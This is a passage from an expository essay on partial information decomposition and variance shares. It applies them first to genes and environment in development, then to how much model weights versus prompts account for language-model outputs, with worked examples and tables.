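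Griffiths and colleagues apply their measure to coding DNA and other factors in a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA (mRNA), the copy of a gene from which a cell makes protein. The following toy version has four possible DNA sequences, each giving a different mRNA. Without polymerase, the enzyme that makes the copy, the cell produces no mRNA.

Suppose an experimenter chooses the four sequences equally often and supplies polymerase half the time. Half the time there is no mRNA, and each of the four kinds appears an eighth of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the sequence leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, because you still don't know whether there is any mRNA. Knowing whether polymerase is present also leaves 1 bit on average, because 2 bits remain when it is present and none when it is absent. Each cause therefore has a specificity of 1 bit.

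Other distributions give very different results:

| Distribution of the causes | Specificity of DNA | Specificity of polymerase |
|---|---|---|
| Four sequences equally likely, polymerase present half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1,024 sequences equally likely, polymerase present half the time | 5 bits | 1 bit |
| Four sequences equally likely, polymerase present 99% of the time | 1.98 bits | 0.08 bits |
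| One sequence, polymerase present half the time | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Griffiths and colleagues show that a cause's specificity is well defined only relative to a probability distribution over the cause's states. Specificity measures how much control the cause could provide if the distribution is even, and how much the cause accounts for existing differences if the distribution is the actual one. For the differences between a liver cell and a nerve cell, DNA has a great deal of specificity under an even distribution over possible sequences, but almost none under the actual distribution, because cells in one body have almost identical DNA.

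This makes it harder to single out genes as the special, information-bearing causes of development. Griffiths and colleagues compare DNA with other cellular causes, including splicing, and conclude that specificity is spread across many factors. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, replies that their challenges can be met. He had earlier proposed counting only biologically normal interventions, which excludes changes that an experimenter could make but that organisms don't normally undergo. That narrows the choice of distribution, though people can still disagree about what is normal.

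The toy model also bears on Jost's claim that little information is unique to the genome. In the first row of the table, BROJA gives 1 bit unique to each cause and no synergy, even though no mRNA appears without both the DNA and the polymerase. The outcome shows whether polymerase was present and, if it was, what the sequence was. (Williams and Beer's measure gives half a bit to each of the four parts.) An organism can therefore depend completely on its environment without most of its genetic information being synergistic.

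### Oyama's view and Rama's measure

Susan Oyama, in her book *The Ontogeny of Information*, argued that the information needed to build an organism arises during development. She was opposing preformationism, the idea that inherited material already contains the plan. The biologist Jacques Monod, for example, thought the necessary information was present from the start but unexpressed, so that building a structure was "not a creation" but "a revelation". Oyama instead urged people to see "development as creation".

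In *Developmental Synergistic Information*, Rama (2026) tries to give Oyama's claim a mathematical form. He thinks the causal specificity measure partly captures the claim, because it allows for causes other than genes. But someone could still treat all those causes as a larger inheritance that specifies the organism in advance. Researchers who test causes one at a time may also miss information that appears only when causes vary together.

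Rama therefore combines specificity with PID. Developmental synergistic information is the total information that the causes provide about the outcome, minus their "union information", which is everything available from at least one cause alone:

Developmental synergistic information = I(X̂;Y) − (Unique + Shared)

Here X̂ is all the causes together, with their values set by intervention. The definition is therefore the synergistic part of a PID, calculated from experimental rather than observational data. Rama doesn't commit to one measure of union information, so the amount of synergy still depends on which measure is chosen.

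Rama describes the method as "intervention on interactions", which could mean either setting several causes jointly or changing the rule by which they combine. The formula measures the first, but Rama illustrates the second by replacing exclusive-or with other logical operations. A PID describes a fixed rule, so if the rule varies too, it becomes another source. If cancer develops in half the population when two genes differ, and in the other half when they match, then knowing both genes gives 0 bits about cancer unless you also know which rule applies.

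Rama concludes that synergistic information isn't in the constituents of development and that parents can't transmit it. In this view, parents transmit DNA, nutrients and other ingredients, and each new organism must reconstruct the interactions between them. This conclusion seems too strong when all the sources are inherited. If two genes determine a trait by exclusive-or, anyone who knows the rule and reads both genes in the fertilised egg can predict the trait before development begins. The information is synergistic because neither gene is enough alone, but the two genes together already contain it.

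The argument is more convincing when one source is an environment that the organism hasn't encountered yet. Even then, the information isn't available in the egg because one source is missing, and this would be equally true if the environment's information were unique.

### Testing the examples

Rama's simplest example, which he takes from the systems biologist Dimitris Anastassiou, has two genes. Each is active in half of healthy people and half of people with cancer, and cancer develops when exactly one of the two is active. This is exclusive-or, so all the information the genes carry about cancer is synergistic. The calculation is correct, but the example is idealised. *Identification of gene interactions associated with disease from gene expression data* (2008) gives a nearly identical case, in which cancer occurs when both genes are on or both are off, and explicitly presents it as hypothetical.

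The flower example is based on real and well-studied genetics. The flowers of thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, have four rings of organs. Three classes of genes, A, B and C, control which organ forms in each ring:

| Organ | A active? | B active? | C active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal | Yes | No | No |
| Petal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stamen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carpel | No | No | Yes |

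Rama's assignment of information differs from what a PID gives. He assigns unique information to A and C but not to B, synergy to A with B and to B with C, and no shared information. This follows the way biologists describe the system, in which A alone specifies sepals and A and B together specify petals.

If the four organs are equally likely, activity in A narrows the organ to a sepal or a petal, and activity in B narrows it to a petal or a stamen. Each gives 1 bit, and together they give 2. This is the two-bit copy, for which BROJA gives 1 bit unique to each source and no synergy. Other measures divide the bits differently, but B's own bit has to be either unique or shared, and Rama's equation contains neither term for B. A and C are always in opposite states, so the information they give about the organ is entirely shared.

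Rama's equations for pairs of genes describe flowers in which the third gene is missing, but this doesn't show that the genes are synergistic. Without C, the flower has only sepals and petals. Both need A, so A doesn't vary, and the one bit that distinguishes them is unique to B. Synergy depends on what you can learn from each source across all the organs, while "petals need both A and B" only describes how one organ forms.

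The third example is supposed to show an interaction between genes and environment. Tadpoles can change shape and metamorphose sooner in response to their surroundings. For instance, wood frog tadpoles raised with predatory dragonfly larvae have smaller bodies and deeper tail fins. However, Rama's sources are food, water and predators, which are all environmental. Without a genetic variable, the example can't show how much information comes from the genome, the environment or both.

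The tadpole example also isn't based on measurements. Rama notes that few studies have examined how conditions such as food, water and predators combine, and he asks readers to imagine some possible results. In one, food and water provide only synergistic information about early metamorphosis, so food alone gives 0 bits. In another, food and predators provide only shared information about it, so food alone gives more than 0 bits. These two results can't both be true of the same tadpoles under the same distribution of conditions.

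He infers synergy from the possibility that low food and low water together speed up metamorphosis more than either does alone, but this would also happen if their effects simply added. Suppose each condition brings metamorphosis forward by a week, and each independently occurs half the time. A statistician estimating heritability would say the two conditions don't interact. Yet knowing one condition gives 0.5 bits of information about the timing and knowing both gives 1.5, so there must be at least 0.5 bits of synergy. PID synergy therefore differs from interaction in the usual statistical sense.

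Rama says that his purpose is mainly theoretical, that working biologists may find the analysis of little practical use, and that his examples leave out probabilities. This omission is serious because without probabilities, none of the terms in his equations has a value. The examples show how PID could be used to describe development, but they don't provide evidence that development is synergistic.

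### Genes as information about the environment

Shea defends a view much closer to the one Oyama rejected. He argues that genes carry information in a stronger sense than correlation, that natural selection put this information in the genome over many generations, and that each organism reads it as it develops. By "reading" he means only that development responds to a gene in a way that selection has favoured, much as it responds to an environmental cue.

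When a gene variant produces a trait that helps its carriers in a particular environment, they leave more offspring, and the variant becomes more common where that environment persists. Finding the variant in an individual then raises the probability that the individual lives in that kind of environment. Shea compares this to a biological thermometer made of two compounds, one more stable in the cold and the other in the heat. The ratio of the two indicates the temperature, but a single molecule picked at random also gives some indication, as a single genome does of its environment.

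An ostrich's genes represent that its skin will rub in certain places, and they also carry an instruction to grow calluses there. The representation would be false if the bird's anatomy changed and one of those places no longer touched the ground, though the calluses might still grow. An average such as mutual information can vary in size, but it can't be false in this way.

This view allows traits to depend on the environment as well as on genes. Shea accepts that the ostrich's skin may need a certain nutrient to develop. But if the nutrient was always present while the trait was evolving, development doesn't use it as a cue. Development uses an environmental feature as a cue only if selection has led it to produce different traits in response to different states of that feature. For example, water fleas grow defensive armour after detecting chemical traces of predators.

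Shea's information is about the environment that the organism is likely to face, while Jost's is about the organism that develops. Once every ostrich has the callus genes, those genes carry 0 bits of Jost's information about which ostriches have calluses, because the genes no longer vary. For Shea, however, a gene that selection has spread to the whole population is as reliable an indicator as it can be, because his probabilities range over the environments in which selection might have taken place, not over the ostriches alive today.

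The Leimar models are good evidence that information of this kind helps to explain development, since the species in them evolves to use whichever cue is more reliable. Shea concedes that biologists could always describe the same process without mentioning representation. But if Shea is right, at least some information relevant to development exists before development starts, and synergy elsewhere wouldn't disprove this.

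### Decompositions of real genetic data

Researchers have computed PIDs from real genetic data, but with genes as both the sources and the target. In *Gene Regulatory Network Inference from Single-Cell Data Using Multivariate Information Measures*, Chan, Stumpf and Babtie (2017) wanted to find out which genes regulate one another, using data on how active each gene is in each of many individual cells. The population is therefore a set of cells, and the variation is between cells.

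Their algorithm, PIDC, takes the genes three at a time and uses Williams and Beer's measure. For each pair of genes, it calculates the fraction of their mutual information that is unique when each other gene in turn is the second source. This fraction tends to be high when the two genes are directly connected, because a third gene then rarely provides the same information. PIDC adds up these fractions and compares the total with each gene's totals for its other partners, since some genes score highly with almost every other gene.

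On simulated networks of 50 and 100 genes, where the true connections are known, PIDC did well against methods that look only at pairs of genes, particularly on the larger networks. Chan and colleagues then applied it to three real datasets, two on blood development and one on early embryos. The true connections in these datasets weren't known, but many of those PIDC found fitted existing biological knowledge. In a companion study, researchers used PIDC on 74 genes in 547 mouse cells that were becoming nerve cells, and found groups of genes active together at different stages.

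Later results were less encouraging. *Evaluating methods of inferring gene regulatory networks highlights their lack of performance* (2018) covers PIDC among other methods and reports poor performance on single-cell data. Chan and colleagues use the decomposition to detect connections between genes. They point out that "source" and "target" imply nothing about mechanism, and each gene takes both roles in turn. A high unique fraction is a reason to test a connection in the laboratory, but it doesn't measure how much one gene contributes to another.

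In *Unveiling complex patterns*, Lacalamita, Monaco and colleagues (2025) decomposed gene activity in tissue samples from studies of liver cancer and autism. They ran the analysis once with genes as the sources and targets and once with patients, then grouped those with similar synergy. They measured shared information as minimum mutual information, which gives the highest shared and synergistic information possible when no component can be negative. They justified this choice by noting that earlier PID measures agree with it when the variables are jointly normal. If gene activity isn't jointly normal, their synergy values could be well above those from another measure.

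None of these studies includes an environmental variable. Studies of genes and environment have also used information theory, but they report net figures, in which synergy and redundancy offset each other. *Information-theoretic gene-gene and gene-environment interaction analysis of quantitative traits* (Chanda, Sucheston and colleagues, 2009) relies partly on one such figure, interaction information. *Multiple Analytical Approaches Reveal Distinct Gene-Environment Interactions in Smokers and Non Smokers* (2011), a study of lung cancer, uses a similar quantity and acknowledges that a value of zero can mean either independence or a mixture of synergy and redundancy.

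No published study appears to compute a full PID with genome and environment as the sources. Plants would be a practical place to start, because researchers can grow genetically identical seeds in several controlled environments and repeat this for many genetic lines. The results would give all three totals for a trait such as flowering time, and those totals would set limits on each part. To test Jost's postulate, researchers would also need to compare lineages at different stages of evolution, using genomes and environments chosen beforehand.

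## Variance shares: heritability and its counterpart for language models

Long before PID existed, geneticists used variance instead of information to separate the contributions of nature and nurture to a trait. The variance of a trait is the average squared distance from the population's mean. If four plants are 12, 20, 28 and 36 cm tall, their mean height is 24 cm, the squared distances are 144, 16, 16 and 144, and the variance is 80.

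A plant's genotype is its genetic makeup. To find the genetic part of the variance, you average the height of each genotype over all the environments and take the variance of those averages. The environmental part is the variance of the averages for each environment. Interaction covers any effect of the environment that differs from one genotype to another, and noise covers differences between individuals with the same genotype and environment:

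V(trait) = V(genes) + V(environment) + V(interaction) + V(noise)

The equation needs a further term, for covariance, if some genotypes turn up more often in some environments.

Heritability in the broad sense is the genetic share of a trait's variance, V(genes)/V(trait), which runs from 0 to 1. Narrow-sense heritability counts only the genetic effects that add up, and breeders use it to predict how much a trait will change when they choose which animals or plants reproduce.

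Researchers can't raise copies of a person in different environments, so they often compare twins. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, the correlation in height is 0.95 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins. Identical twins share roughly all their DNA and fraternal twins about half, so doubling the difference between the correlations gives a heritability of 0.8. This assumes that genetic effects add up and that both kinds of twins share their home environment to the same degree.

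### The same norms of reaction, different shares

A norm of reaction lists the trait that one genotype produces in each environment. Suppose a species has two genotypes, A and B, and grows in cool or warm conditions:

| | Cool | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 20 cm | 28 cm |
| Type B | 12 cm | 36 cm |

Here are the variance shares for four populations of these plants, with no noise and no covariance:

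| Genotypes | Conditions | Genetic share | Environmental share | Interaction share | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | Half cool, half warm | 0% | 80% | 20% | 80 |
| Half A, half B | 90% cool | 26% | 59% | 15% | 39 |
| Half A, half B | All cool | 100% | 0% | 0% | 16 |
| All B | Half cool, half warm | 0% | 100% | 0% | 144 |

In the first population, both types average 24 cm, so the genetic share of the variance is 0. The plants average 16 cm in cool conditions and 32 cm in warm conditions. Each average is 8 cm from the overall mean, so temperature accounts for 64 of the total variance of 80. The other 16 is interaction, because warmth adds 8 cm to type A but 24 cm to type B. Heritability ranges from 0 to 1 across the four populations, even though their norms of reaction are the same.

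In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) called this kind of analysis "local" because its result depends on which genotypes and environments a population contains. A low genetic share could mean that genes have little effect on the trait or that everyone has the same ones.

So heritability doesn't measure how hard a trait is to change. It is 1 in the third population, but a gardener could triple the height of the type B plants by warming the greenhouse. The variance that would remain if everyone had the same environment can also differ from the genetic variance, although the psychologist Arthur Jensen had described the genetic variance that way. The first population has a genetic variance of 0, but if you grew all its plants in the cool, a variance of 16 would remain. Removing a source of variation can even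 increase the total variance. If every plant in the first population were type B, the variance would rise from 80 to 144.

Lewontin also argued that nobody can divide one individual's trait among its causes when those causes interact. If two men lay bricks for a wall, you can count the bricks each laid. But if one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, you can't work out who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Similarly, when a type B plant reaches 36 cm in the warm, you can't split that height into centimetres due to its genes and centimetres due to the warmth.

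He allowed one exception to his argument about populations. If the norms of reaction are parallel, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, so an estimate of that difference from one population holds in others. The variance shares can still change, though. If warmth added 8 cm to both genotypes, temperature would account for none of the variance among plants grown only in cool conditions.

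Real norms of reaction often aren't parallel. Lewontin plotted data on the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, and many of the lines crossed. He thought geneticists should study norms of reaction instead of variance shares, though he acknowledged that geneticists can't measure these norms for complex human traits.

Measures in bits depend on the population in the same way, as the example of DNA and polymerase showed.

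### The defence of heritability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology think heritability is misleading about the genetic causes of human traits. A minority defend a limited causal interpretation, though they usually concede Lewontin's point about individuals.

Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, replies that a causal claim can be true in one population even if it fails in others. It would be irrational to deny that we can know sugar causes diabetes just because no one has studied its effect in every possible environment. We also don't need to know the mechanism. Scientists know that a third copy of chromosome 21 lowers IQ, although they don't fully understand how. Researchers can also test whether an estimate carries over to another population.

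Egeland concludes that a heritability above 0 raises the probability that genetic differences cause some of the differences in a trait, unless interaction or covariance is large. The replies above support this modest claim fairly well. He also infers that changing the genetic variance would change the trait's variance, because the equation defines one in terms of the other, but an equation that is true by definition can't show what would happen in an experiment.

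Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, gives the causal interpretation a more exact form. He takes Griffiths and colleagues' measure of specificity, in which an experimenter sets the cause, and replaces entropy with variance:

V(Y:X̂) = V(Y) − V(Y|X̂)

On this view, heritability measures the influence of the genetic differences that exist in a population. A mutation that causes skin cancer explains none of the differences in risk in a population where nobody carries it, though it would raise the risk of anyone who did. Bourrat argues that causal relationships in many sciences also hold only under certain conditions, so anyone who rejects heritability for this reason would have to reject them too.

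The two sides dispute whether a share that changes so easily should be called causal, even though they could agree on every number in the plant tables. Publishing the norms of reaction along with the shares would settle much of this in practice, because readers could then calculate the shares for other populations. De Villemereuil proposes a division of variance based on these norms, with separate parts for the average norm and for genetic differences between norms.

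### Models, prompts and sampling

Norms of reaction are much easier to measure for language models than for people, because researchers can run the same weights on as many prompts as they like. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) did this with a standard creativity test, which asks for alternative uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote 10 versions of the request and collected 100 responses to each version from each of 12 models. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response.

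They then divided the variance of each outcome into four parts. Sampling, which takes the place of noise, is the variation between responses from the same model to the same prompt. The other parts are the average differences between models, the average differences between prompts, and the interaction between model and prompt. For originality, the interaction accounts for 12.07% of the variance, and the other three parts together account for 87.93%.

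The interaction arises because some prompts help certain models more than others. One prompt told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Compared with the plainest version of the request, this "persona" prompt raised Grok 4.1's average originality from 3.52 to 4.39, but Mistral Nemo's only from 3.33 to 3.50. Grok ranked first of the 12 models on the persona prompt and eleventh on one that asked for step-by-step thinking, so the models' norms of reaction cross.

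Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied how much users would gain if a service chose responses to suit their tastes. To measure how much responses vary by chance, they had nine models answer 497 prompts five times each, without personalisation. The outcome was how much an average user would like each response, as predicted by a statistical model the researchers had fitted to 115,396 votes between pairs of responses. The predictors include the response's accuracy, length and formatting, and which model wrote it.

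| Outcome | Model | Prompt | Interaction | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality (Haase and colleagues) | 40.94% | 36.43% | 12.07% | 10.56% |
| Number of ideas (Haase and colleagues) | 51.25% | 4.22% | 10.83% | 33.70% |
| Predicted appeal to an average user (Fradkin and colleagues) | 7.4% | 44% | 24% | 25% |

In both studies, "model" means more than the weights. Haase and colleagues note that their model share also includes differences in companies' default settings and system instructions, though this report counts system instructions as part of the prompt.

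### Why the shares differ

Much of the difference comes from the choice of prompts. Haase and colleagues worded the same request in different ways, while the other study used many different requests. Some of those requests are probably hard for every model, and a mistake makes a response less appealing whichever model wrote it. This adds to the prompt share, but it doesn't mean users can steer models by rewording their requests.

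Even within a single task, a few prompts can greatly change the variance shares. Three of the ten creativity prompts pushed hardest for unusual ideas: the persona prompt, one that told the model to "be bold, be weird", and one that told it to avoid generic answers. Their average originality scores were between 3.81 and 3.89, while the other seven averaged between 3.46 and 3.63. Leaving out these three and recalculating the shares from the published averages and spreads lowers the prompt share from 36% to about 9% and raises the model share from 41% to about 67%. The models' responses to the other seven prompts are the same in both calculations, so the shares depend on which prompts are included, just as Lewontin argued that heritability depends on which environments are included.

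The prompt's share of the variance also depends on what counts as the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyses results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions for only 2.7%. The prompt's share is therefore over 80% if the prompt is everything a model reads, including the question, but under 3% if it is only the wording of the instructions. In another analysis, three models judged whether chatbots' answers were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of their instructions for less than 0.5%. Messing calculates shares of the uncertainty in an average score, where much of the random variation between responses cancels out, so these figures aren't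 directly comparable with those in the table.

A factor can have a large effect and still account for a small share of the variance. Prompts account for only 4.22% of the variance in the number of ideas, and Haase and colleagues call the effect of prompts negligible. Yet all 12 models produced fewer ideas with the persona prompt than with the plainest prompt, and the average fell from 58 to 20. The share is small because the models differ so much from one another. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas each, and no other model averaged more than 50. None of the prompts asked for a particular number of ideas, either. If half had asked for five and half for fifty, the prompt share would presumably have been much larger.

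Differences between prompts don't fully explain why the model shares differ. With the average differences between prompts set aside, average differences between models account for 64% of the remaining variance in originality, but only 13% in the study of appeal to users. One possible reason is that the creativity study included some fairly small models, while the other study used only large ones. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a model may be consistently original about plastic bottles without being consistently better at answering every kind of question.

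### Variance and BROJA on the AND gate

In the AND gate, an answer is in Polish only if the prompt asks for Polish and the model can write it. A Polish answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. The mean score is 1/4 and the variance is 3/16. Models that can write Polish have an average score of 1/2, and the others have an average of 0. Both averages are 1/4 away from the mean, so the variance between the two kinds of model is 1/16, a third of the total. The prompt accounts for another third by the same reasoning, and the interaction accounts for the remaining third.

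BROJA gives a very different answer. These are the shares of the total variance, or of the total of 0.811 bits:

| Method | Weights only | Prompt only | Shared | Interaction or synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 33% | 33% | No such category | 33% |
| Hi-Fi | 38% | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| BROJA | 0% | 0% | 38% | 62% |

The variance shares describe how well you can predict the score. If you know neither the model nor the prompt, your best prediction is 1/4, and your average squared error is 3/16. Learning only which kind of model ran, or only the prompt, reduces that error by a third, and learning both eliminates it. BROJA's zeros are also correct, but they mean only that neither source gives an advantage over the other in bets on the answer's language.

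Most of the disagreement comes from how the methods treat overlap. With independent sources, the variance method gives each source full credit for whatever it explains alone and assigns the rest to interaction. If you do the same with information, the weights and the prompt get 0.311 bits each, and 0.189 bits remain, which is what Hi-Fi gives. BROJA treats the two 0.311-bit amounts as the same information, so it counts them once and leaves more for synergy.

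The two methods can differ even more. Suppose half the models add a paragraph of caveats, half the prompts ask for an extra paragraph with an example, and the outcome is the number of extra paragraphs. The effects add up, so the variance decomposition attributes half the variance to each source and none to their interaction. BROJA gives 0.5 bits of shared information, 1 bit of synergy and no information unique to either source.

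### When variance is the better tool

Variance is usually better when the outcome is a quantity and the size of the effect matters. Suppose changing the prompt raises a quality score by 1 point, changing the model raises it by 0.1 points, and the effects add up. If every combination is equally likely, the prompt accounts for 99% of the variance and the model for 1%. BROJA assigns 1 bit to each, because each has two equally likely options and the score reveals both choices. The variance shares are more useful to a developer who wants better answers. More generally, Bourrat argues that variance reflects both the range of a cause's influence and its strength, while mutual information does not reflect strength.

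Variance shares also take less data to estimate, because they need only averages and spreads, while PID needs the probability of every output for each combination of model and prompt. Researchers can also use them to decide how many responses to collect. In Fradkin and colleagues' study, sampling produced about as much variation as the interaction between model and prompt. Choosing the best model for a particular prompt from one response per model therefore identified the model with the highest average on the other responses only 69% of the time. Fradkin and colleagues calculate that averaging five responses would raise the reliability of the measurement from 0.48 to 0.82.

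But variance makes little sense for categorical outcomes. Suppose again that the weights fix the language of an answer and the prompt fixes its topic. To calculate a variance, you have to number the four combinations. If you number French history 1, French sport 2, English history 3 and English sport 4, the weights account for 80% of the variance and the prompt for 20%. If you swap the last two numbers, the prompt's 20% becomes interaction. BROJA gives 1 bit unique to each source however you number them.

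Variance shares can also miss differences between models that don't affect the average. Suppose half the models always score 3 on a test, while the other half score 1 or 5 with equal probability. All of them average 3, so the model share is 0% and all the variance counts as sampling. But learning which kind of model ran gives you 1 bit of information about the score.

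## Weights and prompts as the two sources

To calculate a PID for language models, a researcher has to choose a population of models, a distribution of prompts and a way of recording the outputs. A company can sample prompts fairly easily from its logs. The population of models is harder to choose, because people who ask how far training shapes an AI system's answers usually have one system in mind, which has only one set of weights.

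### One model carries zero bits

Suppose you ask a single model for the capitals of 100 countries, each equally often, and it gets them all right. The answers have an entropy of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The question determines the answer, so I(P;Y) is also 6.64 bits. The weights never vary, so I(W;Y) and I(W;Y|P) are both 0. Every non-negative measure therefore sets the shared information, the synergy and the weights' unique information to 0, and assigns all 6.64 bits to the prompt.

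The question "What is the capital of Poland?" doesn't contain the word Warsaw, and the model learned the answer in training. The decomposition still assigns all the bits to the prompt, because the trained weights are the rule linking questions to answers, and once that rule is fixed, the prompt determines the answer.

Variance decomposition has the same problem. Messing points out that when researchers use only one model, its average effect is a constant and drops out of the decomposition. The model's particular reactions to different questions and wordings remain, but they look like differences between the questions and wordings themselves.

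In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a model retains about its training data. They began with the mutual information between the data and the trained model, but nobody can estimate an entropy from one dataset and one model. So they used compression instead, counting a model as holding information about a text if you can encode the text in fewer bits with the model than without it. By this measure, the GPT-style models they trained could store about 3.6 bits per weight.

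At about 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights could store about 3.6 billion bits about its training data and still have an I(W;Y) of 0. This is possible because compression measures what one model stores, whereas mutual information measures how outputs vary with the choice of model. The amount stored also doesn't show how much any particular output depends on the stored information.

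Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, also avoid the problem. They keep the model fixed, vary the text, and measure the mutual information between the text and the model's internal representations of it. Late in pre-training, the larger models discard much of the information that doesn't help predict the text that follows. This describes what training preserves, but it doesn't assign the weights a share of the information that could be compared with the prompt's.

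### Abilities that all the models share

Adding more models helps only where their answers differ. If ten models all name the 100 capitals correctly, I(W;Y) is still 0.

Tendencies that most models share also add little to the information that weights provide about a response. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, which re-examines a claim that language models converge on a narrow range of ideas, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Time was a river in 80.5% of the responses. Whether a response mentions a river therefore has an entropy of 0.71 bits, and knowing which model wrote it can provide at most that much information. If every response had mentioned a river, the entropy would be 0, however much training had contributed to that.

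The models differed more in a less interesting respect. Of the 750 responses, 132 offered a menu of several metaphors instead of one, and these came mostly from five models. A PID would credit the weights with some information about who offers menus. The preference for rivers would largely disappear from the calculation. (Training may not deserve all the credit for the rivers anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody collected human responses for comparison, and people may like rivers too.)

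*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) examines how much of what models don't know shows up as disagreement between them. This method has the same blind spot, because it can't detect errors that all the models share. One common measure of disagreement, BALD, is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If every model gets every prompt, BALD is exactly I(W;Y|P), which equals the weights' unique information plus the synergy. Machine-learning researchers therefore already calculate one quantity used in the decomposition.

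Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that disagreement shrinks slowly as models grow. Their results imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces it by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family. The weights would then tend to carry fewer bits about the output in a population of larger models, even though larger models generally store more knowledge. Similarly, a useful gene variant contributes no bits once every plant has it.

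### Ways of making the weights vary

There are several practical ways to build a population of models, and each answers a different question:

| What varies | What the weights' information measures | What stays constant and counts for 0 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Product | How much it helps to know which company's model ran | Whatever all the products do alike |
| Random seed | How much the accidents of training matter | The training data and whatever they reliably teach |
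| Training checkpoint | How much the stage of training matters | Choices made before the run began |
| Training set | How much particular differences in the data matter | Everything the training sets have in common |

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) has models from seven providers score the same texts. It treats the models as a sample from a wider population of possible models, whereas a comparison of individual products suits someone who has to choose one. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores comes from some texts scoring higher than others across the models. The rest comes from some models giving higher scores overall, from differences in how models interpret particular texts, and from noise.

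How often each product appears also matters. Five equally common products have an entropy of 2.32 bits. If one handles 80% of requests and the others 5% each, the entropy is 1.12 bits, so the maximum information the weights could provide falls by about half.

A random seed sets the model's initial weights and the order in which it meets the training data. Models that differ only in their seeds can reach similar scores while giving different answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten seeds for each of five sizes of small language model. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but on individual multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

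Seeds can make a larger difference to what a model learns later. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on artificial statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models' final training losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then taught each model to calculate angles between cities, using only examples in which all the cities were in the Americas or all were elsewhere. Median accuracy was 0.89 on new examples of this kind, but the models' accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 on questions that mixed the two regions.

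For each run, van der Wal and colleagues provide 154 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the first of which is untrained. Including untrained models is one way to make basic abilities count again, but the result depends on the proportion you include, and nothing about the models determines that proportion. Suppose every trained copy answers a question correctly and the untrained copy never does. The weights then carry 1 bit about whether the answer is right if half the population is untrained, but only 0.06 bits if one copy in 154 is.

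Changing the training data comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask where a behaviour came from. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned each of two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, and the pattern recurred with another pair of base models.

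Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pre-training. Their design separates the base model from the instruction data, but the two main base models also differ in architecture and size, so "pre-training" here covers every difference between them.

Retraining large models many times is expensive, even when only the last stage changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that results varied more between seeds than with any change of data or recipe it tests. It estimates that establishing its largest effect would take about 11 training runs per condition, and that an effect half that size would take about 40.

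A statistician might prefer a population of all the weight settings that are plausible given the training data, each counted in proportion to its probability. This is the standard Bayesian approach, but *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that an exact calculation is generally intractable. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that there is no workable estimator of the mutual information for models as large as language models. A short list of actual models avoids this difficulty, but someone has to choose the list.

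### Training data and weights are different sources

It is tempting to read the weights' information as information from the training data. The data affect the output only by changing the weights, however, so once you know the weights and the prompt, learning what the training data were tells you nothing more about the output. If D is the training data and the prompts don't depend on them, it follows that:

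I(D;Y) ≤ I(W;Y)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't add information about where it came from. (If the training data also influence the prompts, for example because a search tool retrieves the same documents, the data have a second route to the output and the inequality can fail.)

The difference between the two sides is I(W;Y|D), the information that the weights carry beyond the training data. Suppose you train models on dataset A or dataset B, equally often. A certain habit appears in 90% of runs on A and 10% of runs on B, and a model with the habit always shows it. The weights carry 1 bit about whether the habit appears, of which the dataset carries 0.531 bits. The other 0.469 bits come from whatever else differed between runs, such as the seed.

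These other causes can interact. Yang and Park paired the initial weights from ten of their runs with the data orders from the same ten. A run's original performance didn't predict how well its initial weights would do with another data order, or its data order with other initial weights. The result seems to depend on the combination of the two, much as in exclusive-or.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend treating a dataset as defining a probability distribution over trained models, from which each training run draws one. Removing a single example can change the spread of this distribution a lot while barely changing its average. A measure of influence based on averages would miss the change, but mutual information could detect it.

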